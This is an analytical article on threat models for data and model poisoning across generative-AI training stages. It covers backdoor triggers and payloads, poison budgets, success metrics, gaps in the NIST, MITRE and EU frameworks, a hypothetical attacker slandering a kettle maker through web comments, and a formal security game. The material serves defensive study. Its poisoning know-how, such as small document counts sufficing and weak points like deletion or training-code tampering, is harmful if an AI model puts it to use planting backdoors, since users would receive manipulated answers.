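# Threat models for the training of generative AI: what attackers can reach, what they can change, and what decides the damage

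## How a generative model is trained, and what a threat model is

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code. Language models, the most widely used kind, write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Generative models learn their behaviour through training rather than following rules written by engineers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in a large collection of examples. Strangers wrote many of those examples, and a model often passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. Anyone who can change the examples, the weights or the training software can change what the finished model does.

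A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and limits, and of what counts as a successful attack. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a model is safe from tampering, because the same model may withstand a stranger who adds a few web pages to its data but fail against an employee who can overwrite its weights. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence training. Finding them requires tracing the model from its first data to its last owner.

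### From web crawl to released model

Most developers publish little about how they build their models, so the fullest accounts come from open projects. Closed laboratories may work differently in ways outsiders cannot see. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and publish the data, code and checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) from every stage.

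Work on a generative model begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the public web and saves the raw pages it finds. Website owners and their visitors control the text on those pages. The operator of the crawl, which may be the developer or an outside organization such as Common Crawl, chooses which pages to collect.

The developer then curates the archive or uses a dataset that somebody else has curated. Software extracts the readable text, drops duplicates and poor pages, and mixes the rest with other sources. The Olmo 3 team assembled a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, including academic papers, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. One of the team's methods repeats documents that score well for quality. A filter may therefore remove a page planted by an attacker, but if the page passes as high quality, it may enter the training mix several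 times.

Pretraining turns the curated corpus into a base model. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the algorithm adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each token adds one term to the sum, whoever wrote it, and nothing in the formula separates an honest sentence from a planted one. The developer runs this stage on its own machines or on rented ones. Building the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and 47 of those days went on the base model.

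Many developers end pretraining with a shorter run on selected material, called mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for this stage, mostly mathematics, code and general knowledge, and included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recipe that adds records of software agents at work from the start of mid-training. About 10 trillion tokens of that project's pretraining text are synthetic, or machine-generated. Instruction data may therefore enter training long before fine-tuning, and some of the training text may come from another model.

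A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages of training, together called post-training, change that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to follow instructions using prompts paired with good answers. These pairs come from contractors, volunteers, chatbot users and other models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, lists 2.1 million pairs, about one in seven of them from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. That set is small compared with a pretraining corpus. A hundred planted pairs would make up about 0.005 percent of the fine-tuning set, while a hundred planted web pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up less than two millionths of one percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens.

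Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. Human raters or another model choose the better answer, following instructions set by the developer. Some developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, diagram this arrangement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and note that OpenAI did not release the reward model. Outsiders therefore could not inspect it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and penalises the model for drifting far from where it started.

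In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring the results, but no example answers. The model makes many attempts, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides Olmo 3's reinforcement learning into two workloads, a generator that writes the attempts and a trainer that updates the weights from them. K2-Horizon's tasks run in a sandbox, with a search engine or against a simulated user. Because the model writes the text it trains on, an outsider has to tamper with the tasks, the environment or the scorer to influence training.

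The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models checkpoint by checkpoint. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, from a Swiss project, went through reinforcement learning before DPO. The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and did the supervised fine-tuning last. A threat model that assumes reinforcement learning always follows training on poisoned fine-tuning data would be wrong for that K2-Horizon model.

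The developer may keep the weights and offer the model as a service, or publish the weights on a hosting site for anyone to download. Open projects release many versions of a model. The K2-Horizon release has 380 checkpoints and 23 quantised builds, which store the weights at lower precision so that they fit smaller machines, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a checkpoint from every major stage. Others can then train further from any of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models that began as Apertus 1.0 checkpoints and went through more pretraining and a new round of post-training. One project controlled both the original and the later training in that case, but often a company fine-tunes weights that it downloaded from strangers and cannot repeat the work that produced them.

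Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and many learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a caption. Their training stages are now much like those of language models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports and finds the same sequence in all of them: pretraining, continued training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An attacker can target the pictures, the captions or the way they are matched.

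### The basic terms

Data poisoning means inserting, altering or deleting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Model poisoning means tampering with the weights or the training procedure, not only the data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by who trains the model. In data poisoning the victim trains it on bad data using its own procedure, whereas in model poisoning the attacker trains it and hands over the result. Fendley and colleagues also found that researchers use terms inconsistently. Some use "poisoning" only for data poisoning, and "stealthy" can mean either that a poison is hard to detect or that there is little of it. Nearly all the attacks they reviewed insert or replace text, and hardly anyone has studied deletion. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack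 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add that "poisoning" is too vague a term unless one names what was poisoned, since a pretraining corpus and a set of preference labels have different suppliers and different safeguards.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular condition, called the trigger. The output or action that the backdoor produces is the payload. Some triggers are odd strings of characters that no ordinary user would type, so someone has to enter them into the finished model deliberately. Others are topics, sentence structures or company names that appear in ordinary use, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after training. Poisoning can also work without a backdoor, for example by making a model worse at everything.

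A targeted attack aims to produce a chosen result on chosen inputs, while an indiscriminate attack aims to cause errors in general. Older papers define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Some papers call an attack targeted if it concerns a few particular inputs, and others if the attacker dictates the exact output. An attack that makes a model answer one person's questions incorrectly, without the attacker choosing the wrong answers, is targeted only in the first sense.

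The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Interpreting it requires knowing how the answers were sampled, because language models usually draw each token at random from the likely candidates. Suppose every answer to a triggered prompt has a 30 percent chance of containing the payload. A tester who draws one answer per prompt will report about 30 percent. Another who draws ten, and counts a success if any contains the payload, will report about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A third who always takes the most probable token may see no payload. Testers also need to run the prompts without the trigger. If the payload still appears, the attacker has not planted a backdoor. If the model has become worse at ordinary work, its owner may notice and discard it.

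These threat models concern training, whereas attacks on a finished model's inputs leave its weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. These attacks affect only the systems that take in the attacker's text, while poisoned weights are in every copy of the model and reach every user. A backdoor with an unusual trigger involves both training and input, because the attacker must first reach the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input.

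### Early history

The distinction is older than generative models. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) drew it with intrusion detection in mind, where software learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic. The paper called an attack causative if it alters training by influencing the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and probes the learner for gaps. It also separated integrity attacks, which get a hostile event accepted as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Members of the same Berkeley group soon showed, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues), that an attacker with access to 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely known filter, useless, and that a narrower version of the attack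 could stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks. In its threat model, a user wants a network, and a trainer builds it or offers one for download. The user accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on test images that the trainer has never seen. The trainer may change anything in the training procedure, so the attack counts as model poisoning, although Gu and colleagues relied mainly on mislabelled images. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on images in which stop signs with a small sticker were labelled "speed limit". The network classified more than 90 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87 and 90 percent, depending on the sticker, against 90 percent for a network trained without the backdoor, so the user's check would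 have been unlikely to reveal the attack.

Gu and colleagues then retrained such a network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user might. The network was a backdoored detector that gave random answers when the sticker was present. After retraining, its accuracy was 74.9 percent without the sticker and 61.6 percent with it, while an honestly built network reached 70.2 percent on the stickered images. Retraining had weakened the backdoor considerably but had not removed it. Researchers have been concerned ever since with persistence, meaning how far planted behaviour survives later training on clean data.

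### An example: the website commenter

A hypothetical attacker can post comments on public websites and do nothing else. She has a grudge against Halden, a fictional maker of kettles, and wants language models released next year to tell anyone who asks about Halden kettles that they catch fire. The company's name is the trigger and the false claim is the payload. Customers will type the name themselves, so she doesn't need access to the finished model.

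She has access only to comment boxes that are open to everybody. She can add text but cannot edit or delete what others wrote, and she has no access to the developer's fine-tuning sets, weights or code. She has read public accounts of how developers build a corpus, but she does not know which sites the next crawl will visit, when it will visit them, or what the filters remove.

Her poison budget, the limit that a threat model sets on how much an attacker may change, is 500 comments of at most 200 words each. The poison count, the number of poisoned documents in the training data, will probably be lower because moderators delete comments and crawlers miss pages. She cannot calculate the poison rate, which is the share of all training data that is poisoned, because she does not know how large the corpus is.

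After the model is released, a tester asks it 100 differently worded questions about Halden kettles, draws one answer to each at the developer's default settings, and counts the answers that assert a fire risk. The attack succeeds if at least 50 answers do, and no more than 5 do when the tester asks the same questions about another kettle maker. The second condition excludes a model that calls all kettles dangerous. The tester also has to switch off web search, because the model might otherwise find one of the comments online and repeat it, which would be an attack on its input, not its weights.

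## What a training-stage threat model must specify

The kettle attacker example specified her goal, her capability (what she can touch), her knowledge, her budget, how well she must hide and what counts as success. If researchers leave any of these out, readers may fill in their own assumptions. Two papers can then report opposite results about "data poisoning" without contradicting each other, because they assume different attackers.

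### Goal and capability

The NIST guide offers a standard vocabulary for the first two fields. NIST published the current edition in March 2025, and Vassilev and colleagues have since noted an error on one page.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by four goals. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and consistent use of the model. An integrity attack makes the model produce output that suits the attacker, such as the false claim about Halden kettles. A privacy attack obtains restricted information, such as training data or weights. Misuse enablement removes the owner's restrictions on the model's output. The guide lists no such goal for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The previous edition called misuse enablement "abuse". According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the renamed class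 also includes data poisoning.

The attacker's goal determines what a tester has to look for. An attacker whose goal is misuse enablement might tamper with preference data to teach a model to stop refusing requests that contain a certain word. A tester could find that behaviour by sending forbidden requests with and without unusual words, but this test would not show whether an attacker had changed what the model says about other subjects, such as kettles.

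The guide lists four capabilities for attackers of generative AI. Training data control means inserting or modifying training samples, and model control means modifying the weights. Query access means sending prompts to a finished model, and resource control means changing documents or web pages that a finished model reads. Only data and model control concern training. Model control covers both someone who downloads open weights and edits them and a customer who uploads examples to a developer's fine-tuning service. Unlike the downloader, the customer has no direct access to the weights, and the developer can inspect everything she uploads.

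The guide's list of attacker capabilities is longer for predictive AI and includes source code control, which is not on the generative list. An attacker with this control can change the code of the learning algorithm, its random number generator or a library it uses. Vassilev and colleagues note that this can be enough to plant a backdoor, particularly when the owner outsources training.

An attacker who alters the training software does not fit well under either training data control or model control, as the guide defines them. For example, a programmer could make the software that feeds text to a language model repeat certain documents a hundred times. An audit of the stored corpus would find nothing, because the corpus is unchanged. A checksum that the developer computes at release would not reveal the change either, because the weights already carry its effect when training ends. In reinforcement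 learning, she could alter the program that scores the model's attempts without editing a stored example or a weight.

The guide's generative list leaves out attackers who can change source code, so a developer who treats the list as complete will check the data and the weights but trust the code. The generative chapter does mention third-party software as a supply-chain risk. The omission could be defended because the guide covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. But the same reasoning would also remove source code from the predictive list.

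### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what a user could learn by sending queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the model but not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attackers mainly to test systems and defences against the worst case. A defence that fails such a test may still stop a real outsider.

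These terms suit attacks on a finished model. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus acts before the weights exist, but she can know the training procedure, including which sources the developer crawls, what the filters remove and which stages follow. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets researchers test whether the attack works on it. That assumption is reasonable for open projects such as Olmo 3, but at a closed laboratory, perhaps only employees know the procedure.

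Attackers can sometimes plant a backdoor without access to the model's original training data, although such access had been a common assumption. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, describes backdoors that researchers planted using only data unlike the original.

An attacker's knowledge may also differ between planting a backdoor and using it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) assume white-box access during training and black-box access afterwards, and hold that planting a backdoor requires at least grey-box access. The kettle attacker meets that requirement only if reading public accounts of corpus building counts as partial knowledge, so a threat model must specify whether it does.

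### Budget

The NIST guide limits how much the attacker may change only to "a subset of the training data". Suppose two attackers have the same goal, access and knowledge but different budgets. One can place 250 documents in a corpus of any size. The other can place one document in every million, perhaps because she runs a forum that makes up a steady share of every crawl. The developer enlarges the corpus from 100 million documents to 10 billion and wants to know whether this has made the model safer.

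The first attacker still has 250 documents, but her share of the corpus has fallen from 2.5 per million to 0.025 per million. The second attacker's share is the same, but her count has risen from 100 documents to 10,000. If the damage depends on the share, enlarging the corpus weakens the first attacker and doesn't affect the second. If it depends on the count, the first attacker is as dangerous as before and the second is much more so. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, cites a finding that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which suggests that the count matters. On that evidence, the larger corpus doesn't protect the developer from either attacker, but a threat model that gave only a poison rate for the first would have implied that it did.

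A threat model that gives the attacker's budget in money must also state what the attacker can do. The same survey puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, at roughly 60 dollars for some 40,000 images. That price applies to an attacker who can take over web addresses already on the list. The kettle attacker could not get the same reach through comment boxes for 60 dollars.

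### Stealth and success as formulas

Fendley and colleagues offer the most explicit scheme for the remaining fields, which describes an attack by four specifications. The poison set is the data the attacker chooses to tamper with. The trigger function is the change she makes to an input and any change she makes to its label or answer. The poison behaviour is the change she wants in the model's output. Deployment covers whether she poisons the data or the model, and whether she has to add a trigger.

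They then measure the attack by six metrics: attack success rate, clean performance, efficiency, persistence, clean label and stealthiness. They later count seven, apparently because they treat the stealthiness of the poisoned data and of the poisoned model as separate metrics.

For n triggered test inputs the attack success rate is

ASR(M) = (1/n) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where M is the poisoned model, xᵢ is an input with the trigger in it, yᵢ is the reference answer, and F scores the output from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). In an untargeted attack on a classifier, F is 1 whenever the output differs from the correct label. In a targeted attack it is 1 only when the output equals the label that the attacker chose. For an attack on a quality such as tone, F can be any value in between. An average of 0.5 may then mean that half the answers contain an outright insult, or that every answer is mildly rude.

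Clean performance uses m ordinary inputs:

CPM(M) = (1/m) Σ C(M(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where C scores performance at whatever task the tester chooses. The poison rate is

PR = (poisoned training examples) / (all training examples),

and efficiency is the relationship between PR and the other measures, so it is a curve and not a single number. Persistence is

ASR(δ(M)),

where δ is a later change to the model, such as further training on clean data or an attempt to remove the backdoor.

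In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, a few of which an attacker has replaced. A tester then runs 200 prompts that contain the attacker's trigger and 400 ordinary ones, samples one answer to each at the default settings, and scores every answer 0 or 1. The developer fine-tunes the model again on clean pairs, and the tester reruns the 200 prompts that contain the trigger.

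| Poisoned pairs | Poison rate (share of pairs) | Attack success rate | Clean performance | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0/200 = 0.00 | 344/400 = 0.86 | 0/200 = 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 80/200 = 0.40 | 344/400 = 0.86 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 150/200 = 0.75 | 340/400 = 0.85 | 60/200 = 0.30 |
| 200 | 1% | 160/200 = 0.80 | 332/400 = 0.83 | 70/200 = 0.35 |

Increasing the number of poisoned pairs from 50 to 100 raises the attack's success rate by 35 percentage points. Another 100 pairs raise it by only 5 points and lower the model's clean performance by 2 points. Fendley and colleagues report that attacks often show such diminishing returns.

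The example also shows gaps in the formulas. They assume the model gives one fixed output for each input, so the tester has to add the sampling rule. Persistence measures how much success remains, not what share of the original success that is. The attack with 100 poisoned pairs loses 60 percent of its success and scores 0.30, the same as an attack that began at 0.30 and lost nothing. The poison rate counts examples regardless of length. If the 100 poisoned pairs have 600 tokens each and the clean ones 300, the poison rate is 0.5 percent of pairs but about 1 percent of tokens.

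Testing clean performance only in mathematics or translation would not reveal that a model slandered every kettle maker. Fendley and colleagues allow several measures of clean performance at once, so a tester can add one that counts unwanted payloads on untriggered prompts, but their scheme does not require it.

How stealthy an attack must be depends on who inspects the data or the model. The kettle attacker must get past forum moderators and the developer's filters, while someone who distributes a poisoned model must get past whoever tests it. Fendley and colleagues propose scoring the stealth of poisoned data by how natural the text is, and that of a poisoned model by how well it evades a given detector, such as one that searches its internal representations for statistical traces of poisoning. In a clean-label attack, a human judge would also agree with the label on every poisoned example.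 Image researchers can approximate this condition by limiting how far each pixel changes, but text has no equally simple limit, since inserting the single word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Strings, concepts and deletions

Fendley and colleagues divide triggers into concrete triggers and meta-triggers. A concrete trigger is a fixed operation on the text, such as adding a specific meaningless string to the end of a sentence. A meta-trigger is a condition that the text as a whole must meet, such as having a certain grammatical construction, style or subject. In one early attack they review, researchers worked the idea of a waitress into restaurant reviews, and the wording differed in each review.

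Whether the trigger is a fixed string or a concept affects both defence and measurement. A developer who knows the string can find every copy with a text search, but finding a concept takes a classifier, which makes mistakes. If the payload is also a concept, someone has to judge whether each answer contains it, so the measured success rate depends partly on the judge. The effect of training on a concept can also spread beyond the training examples. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers shifted a model's responses, even on prompts unlike those in the training set.

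Deletion, which Fendley and colleagues call understudied, could work with either kind of trigger. An attacker could remove words from a document or whole documents from the corpus. A website owner can delete pages, and so can an employee who writes the filtering rules. The formulas fit insertion better than deletion. If an attacker deletes every recall notice for a dangerous kettle, no poisoned document remains in the corpus, so the poison rate, read literally, is zero. A filter that inspects the surviving documents would find nothing suspicious. To detect the deletion, the developer would need a record of what the crawl originally contained. The NIST definition of training data control has the same gap because it mentions only inserting and modifying samples.

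### Who supplies the trigger

In the part of the NIST guide on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They have in mind an attacker who adds a pattern to some training images and later adds the same pattern to the image she wants the system to misread. A page later, they qualify the claim by naming source code control as another way to plant the backdoor. An attacker who controls the source code need not control the training data, but someone must still add the pattern that triggers the backdoor afterwards.

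Much of the claim holds for a language model whose trigger is a nonsense string, because the attacker has to get the string into the model's input. Makhlouf and colleagues assume an attacker who sends input containing the trigger to the finished model.

The claim fails when ordinary users supply the trigger, as Halden's customers do. Fendley and colleagues cover this case with an "identity trigger", a trigger function that changes nothing, so an attacker can tamper with the training data and leave every later input alone. They also describe "virtual prompt" attacks, in which a fine-tuned model responds to a topic as though someone had secretly told it to be negative about a named politician. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data in this way raised the rate of negative responses from 0 to 40 percent. A rate of 40 percent would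 count as failure by the kettle attacker's standard, but it might still harm the politician.

It seems safer to define a backdoor by the condition in the input that triggers it, and to state separately who puts that condition there. The NIST claim would hold if only attacks in which the attacker modifies test inputs counted as backdoors and the others counted as targeted poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It classifies Shadowcast, an attack that plants innocent-looking pairs of images and text, as data poisoning because the harm appears on benign inputs. But the generative part of the NIST guide does not follow this distinction. Its account of targeted poisoning includes queries that contain "a particular trigger word or phrase", and its list of capabilities for generative AI leaves out test data control.

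The choice of trigger affects which defences work. Screening prompts for strange strings may stop an attacker who has to deliver her own trigger, but a filter that blocks the name of a kettle company would also block its customers' questions. A trigger that ordinary users type reaches more people but makes the attack less secret, since anyone who asks about Halden may notice the planted claim. Backdoors that respond to ordinary strings also differ in how well they survive later training.

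### Where the frameworks draw their boundaries

A threat model must also specify when the attacker acts, and the published frameworks divide the process differently. Makhlouf and colleagues use four stages: data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning with alignment, and deployment. Natanzi and Tang use eight, but four of those cover the finished system and a single one covers all of post-training. One of their seven attacker types, the "corpus/data adversary", can influence pretraining, instruction, preference or evaluation data. This type includes both the kettle attacker and a contractor who marks the wrong answer as better, although the two reach different data and have to evade different people. When Natanzi and Tang classify papers, they record the stage, the security objective, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the defence, but not the poison budget.

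*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks by whether they take place before, during or after fine-tuning. It excludes large-scale poisoning of pretraining data because that requires different resources and capabilities. Within fine-tuning, it is more precise about access than the NIST guide, distinguishing an attacker who contributes training data from one who edits the weights directly, one who distributes an adapter (a small add-on set of weights) and one who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service. However, its phases are relative to a particular developer. A tampered model can leave one company after fine-tuning and reach another before that company fine-tunes it, so the same file can belong to two phases.

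Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", in which a model departs from its safety policy without any trigger. In their tests, harmless fine-tuning examples alone could weaken the safeguards of models already trained to follow instructions, so a measured loss of safety does not prove that there was an attacker. They found that attack success varied strongly from model to model and did not rise steadily with size. This suggests adding the victim model to the list of what a threat model must specify, because a result from one model, at one stage of its training, may not carry over to another.

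*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks together as three families of attack that use data to act on the model. The group includes attacks during both training and use.

MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by tactic rather than by training stage. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes tactics as the adversary's goals at each stage of an attack. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, an archived summary, lists techniques such as "Poison Training Data" and "Manipulate AI Model". "Poison Training Data" could describe tampering with either a web page or a preference label. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique, in which "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. The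 rating helps a defender judge how seriously to take a technique, but "feasible" does not specify the number of poisoned examples or the success rate.

The EU's AI Act is broader still. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data set (data poisoning) and of "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). This definition of model poisoning covers a tampered model that a developer downloads and builds on, but does not clearly cover tampering with the developer's own training code, which Fendley and colleagues would count. A contractor with permission to edit the data is hard to describe as an unauthorised third party, as is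 the kettle attacker, who was allowed to post a comment. The article requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but sets no poison budget or success threshold. The provider of a high-risk system, or whoever writes the technical standards, still has to decide which attackers the system must withstand. General-purpose models with systemic risk have their own requirements in Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses separately.

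## The attacker written as a formal game with a budget

These frameworks describe attackers in words, and readers can disagree about what the words permit. Cryptographers avoid this by defining the attacker in a security game, a short procedure with two players. The attacker acts only at set points, and a challenger carries out all the honest steps. The procedure defines what the attacker sees before each move and what counts as a win. A system is secure if no efficient attacker, meaning one with a realistic amount of computing time, wins noticeably more often than by luck.

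Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, give a small example from privacy research. The attacker writes all but one of the documents in a training set and proposes two candidates for the last place. The challenger tosses a coin to choose between them, trains a model on the completed set and shows the model to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was included. Blind guessing is right half the time, so if the attacker is right 80 percent of the time, the model must reveal something about individual documents in its training data.

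### A game with training rounds

Villa and colleagues also define a larger game that covers both the training and the use of an AI system. They mainly want to restrict what AI agents may do, but the training rounds also describe data poisoning. Without an attacker, the system runs three kinds of algorithm. In round i, GENERATE_DATAᵢ selects a corpus from the source, which stands for all the data there is to learn from, and LEARNᵢ trains the model on that corpus. After r rounds, INFER produces a result from a prompt and its context, such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved web page. For a language model, round 1 might be pretraining, round 2 supervised fine-tuning and round 3 preference training.

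A set of flags, called ATK, lists the attacker's powers. The game has 16 lines.

| Line | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The challenger starts with an empty model and the attacker with an empty memory. |
| 3 | The players repeat lines 4 to 8 for each of the r rounds. |
| 4 | GENERATE_DATAᵢ selects the clean corpus for the round. |
| 5 | If see_modelᵢ₋₁ is on, the attacker sees the model as it stood after the previous round. |
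| 6 | The attacker submits a corpus of her own and updates her memory. |
| 7 | If inject_learnᵢ is off, the challenger discards her corpus and keeps the clean one. |
| 8 | LEARNᵢ trains the model on the corpus that line 7 leaves. |
| 9 | If see_modelᵣ is on, the attacker sees the finished model. |
| 10 | If black_box is on, she may send queries to the finished model. |
| 11 | She chooses a prompt and a context. |
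| 12 | If inject_infer is off, the challenger empties the context. |
| 13 | INFER produces the result. |
| 14 | If φ is true of the prompt, context and result, the attacker loses. |
| 15 | If ψ is true of the whole game, she loses. |
| 16 | Otherwise she wins. |

Both φ and ψ are predicates, functions that return true or false. φ is true when the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. ψ rules out trivial wins. Villa and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls the data in every round, trains the model to answer that elephants can fly, and then asks it whether they can. To detect such wins, ψ takes as input a record of the game, including the clean and altered corpus of each round. If no injection flag for training is on, ψ is always false.

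Models also fail when nobody attacks them, so Villa and colleagues subtract an ordinary failure rate. They call a system p-complete if, after honest training, its result satisfies φ with probability at least p, whichever efficient algorithm picks the prompt and context. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 0.97 and she wins 60 percent of the time, her advantage is 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. The system is secure against a given set of flags if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a stated bound.

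With this baseline, the definition can count even a badly poisoned model as secure. If models of this kind reliably get even one question wrong, the algorithm that picks the prompt may always ask that question, which makes p close to 0. No attacker's advantage can exceed p, because the probability of winning cannot exceed 1. A usable baseline needs a fixed pool of questions, the same with and without the attack.

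### What the game leaves open

Villa and colleagues write that an attacker with the injection flag "can add" chosen input to the training rounds, but lines 6 to 8 permit much more. The challenger trains on whatever corpus the attacker submits, so she could replace trillions of tokens with one sentence. Their own backdoor example also involves more than adding text, because the attacker keeps the original versions of a recipe out of the corpus and puts altered versions in. The kettle attacker can post comments but cannot remove anyone else's text.

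The same lines also require the attacker to submit a complete corpus without seeing the clean one. She can read the source, but if GENERATE_DATAᵢ selects from it at random, she cannot know what it selected, so she cannot submit the clean corpus plus 250 documents. A real commenter can add her text without knowing the rest of the corpus, because the crawler combines it with everybody else's.

A suitable ψ could impose a budget by making the attacker lose whenever she changes more than a permitted amount. Villa and colleagues give no formula for ψ, although it determines which attacks count. Like the attacker in the elephant example, the kettle attacker trains a model on a falsehood and relies on somebody asking about it. If ψ excluded every attack of that form, it would exclude much of data poisoning. The kettle attacker's win would be worth studying because she controls only 500 comments,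 not the whole corpus, so ψ needs a numerical limit to separate the two cases.

No flag lets the attacker alter an algorithm. GENERATE_DATAᵢ and LEARNᵢ run as the developer wrote them, so the game leaves out a programmer who tampers with the filters or the training code, and anyone who swaps the weights between rounds. It therefore misses much of model poisoning, such as training with an altered loss function. The game fits reinforcement learning particularly badly, because GENERATE_DATAᵢ receives the source but not the model. The model's own attempts and their scores must therefore arise inside LEARNᵢ, where the attacker cannot touch them. An extra flag could let her replace LEARNᵢ, but it would need a budget too, because someone free to rewrite the training code can produce any model she likes. Fendley and colleagues suggest one possible unit for that budget, the number of training updates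 that the attacker poisons.

In the game, the attacker always chooses the final prompt. That suits a backdoor triggered by a nonsense string, since she has to deliver the string herself. It makes the kettle attacker's task too easy, because her victims choose their own words. She can win the game with one phrasing that draws a bad answer, but by her own definition she succeeds only if the false claim appears in answers to at least 50 of 100 differently worded questions. Letting her choose the prompt also mixes poisoning with jailbreaks. An attacker with query access can try prompts on the finished model until one gets past its restrictions, and she wins whether or not she poisoned anything. Testers can isolate the effect of poisoning by comparing her chance of winning with the injection flag on and off, keeping the other flags fixed.

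Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable". A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but open-ended text needs a person or another model as judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured advantage. Any violation of φ also counts, so an attacker who wanted the model to make a claim about fires wins if it gets the kettle's price wrong. Finally, φ covers only one result at a time. If a poisoned model recommends a rival's kettle in nine answers out of ten, each answer may be acceptable, and only their frequency would reveal the attack.

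### Budgets as sets of permitted datasets

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples, has used explicit budgets for decades. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines a budget as the set of datasets the attacker may give the learner. Let S be the clean training set, with n examples, and let k be the largest number of changes allowed. Each kind of tampering has its own set of permitted datasets.

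| Operation | Permitted datasets | Clean examples left after k changes | Largest k if ε = 20% and n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | All of S plus at most k new examples | n | 250 |
| Deletion | S with at most k examples missing | n − k | 200 |
| Substitution | S with at most k examples overwritten | n − k | 200 |

Gao and colleagues also define label flipping, which changes the answers attached to examples but not the examples themselves, and a combined budget of k deletions and k insertions. They consider the combined budget essentially as powerful as substitution, except that it can change the size of the dataset.

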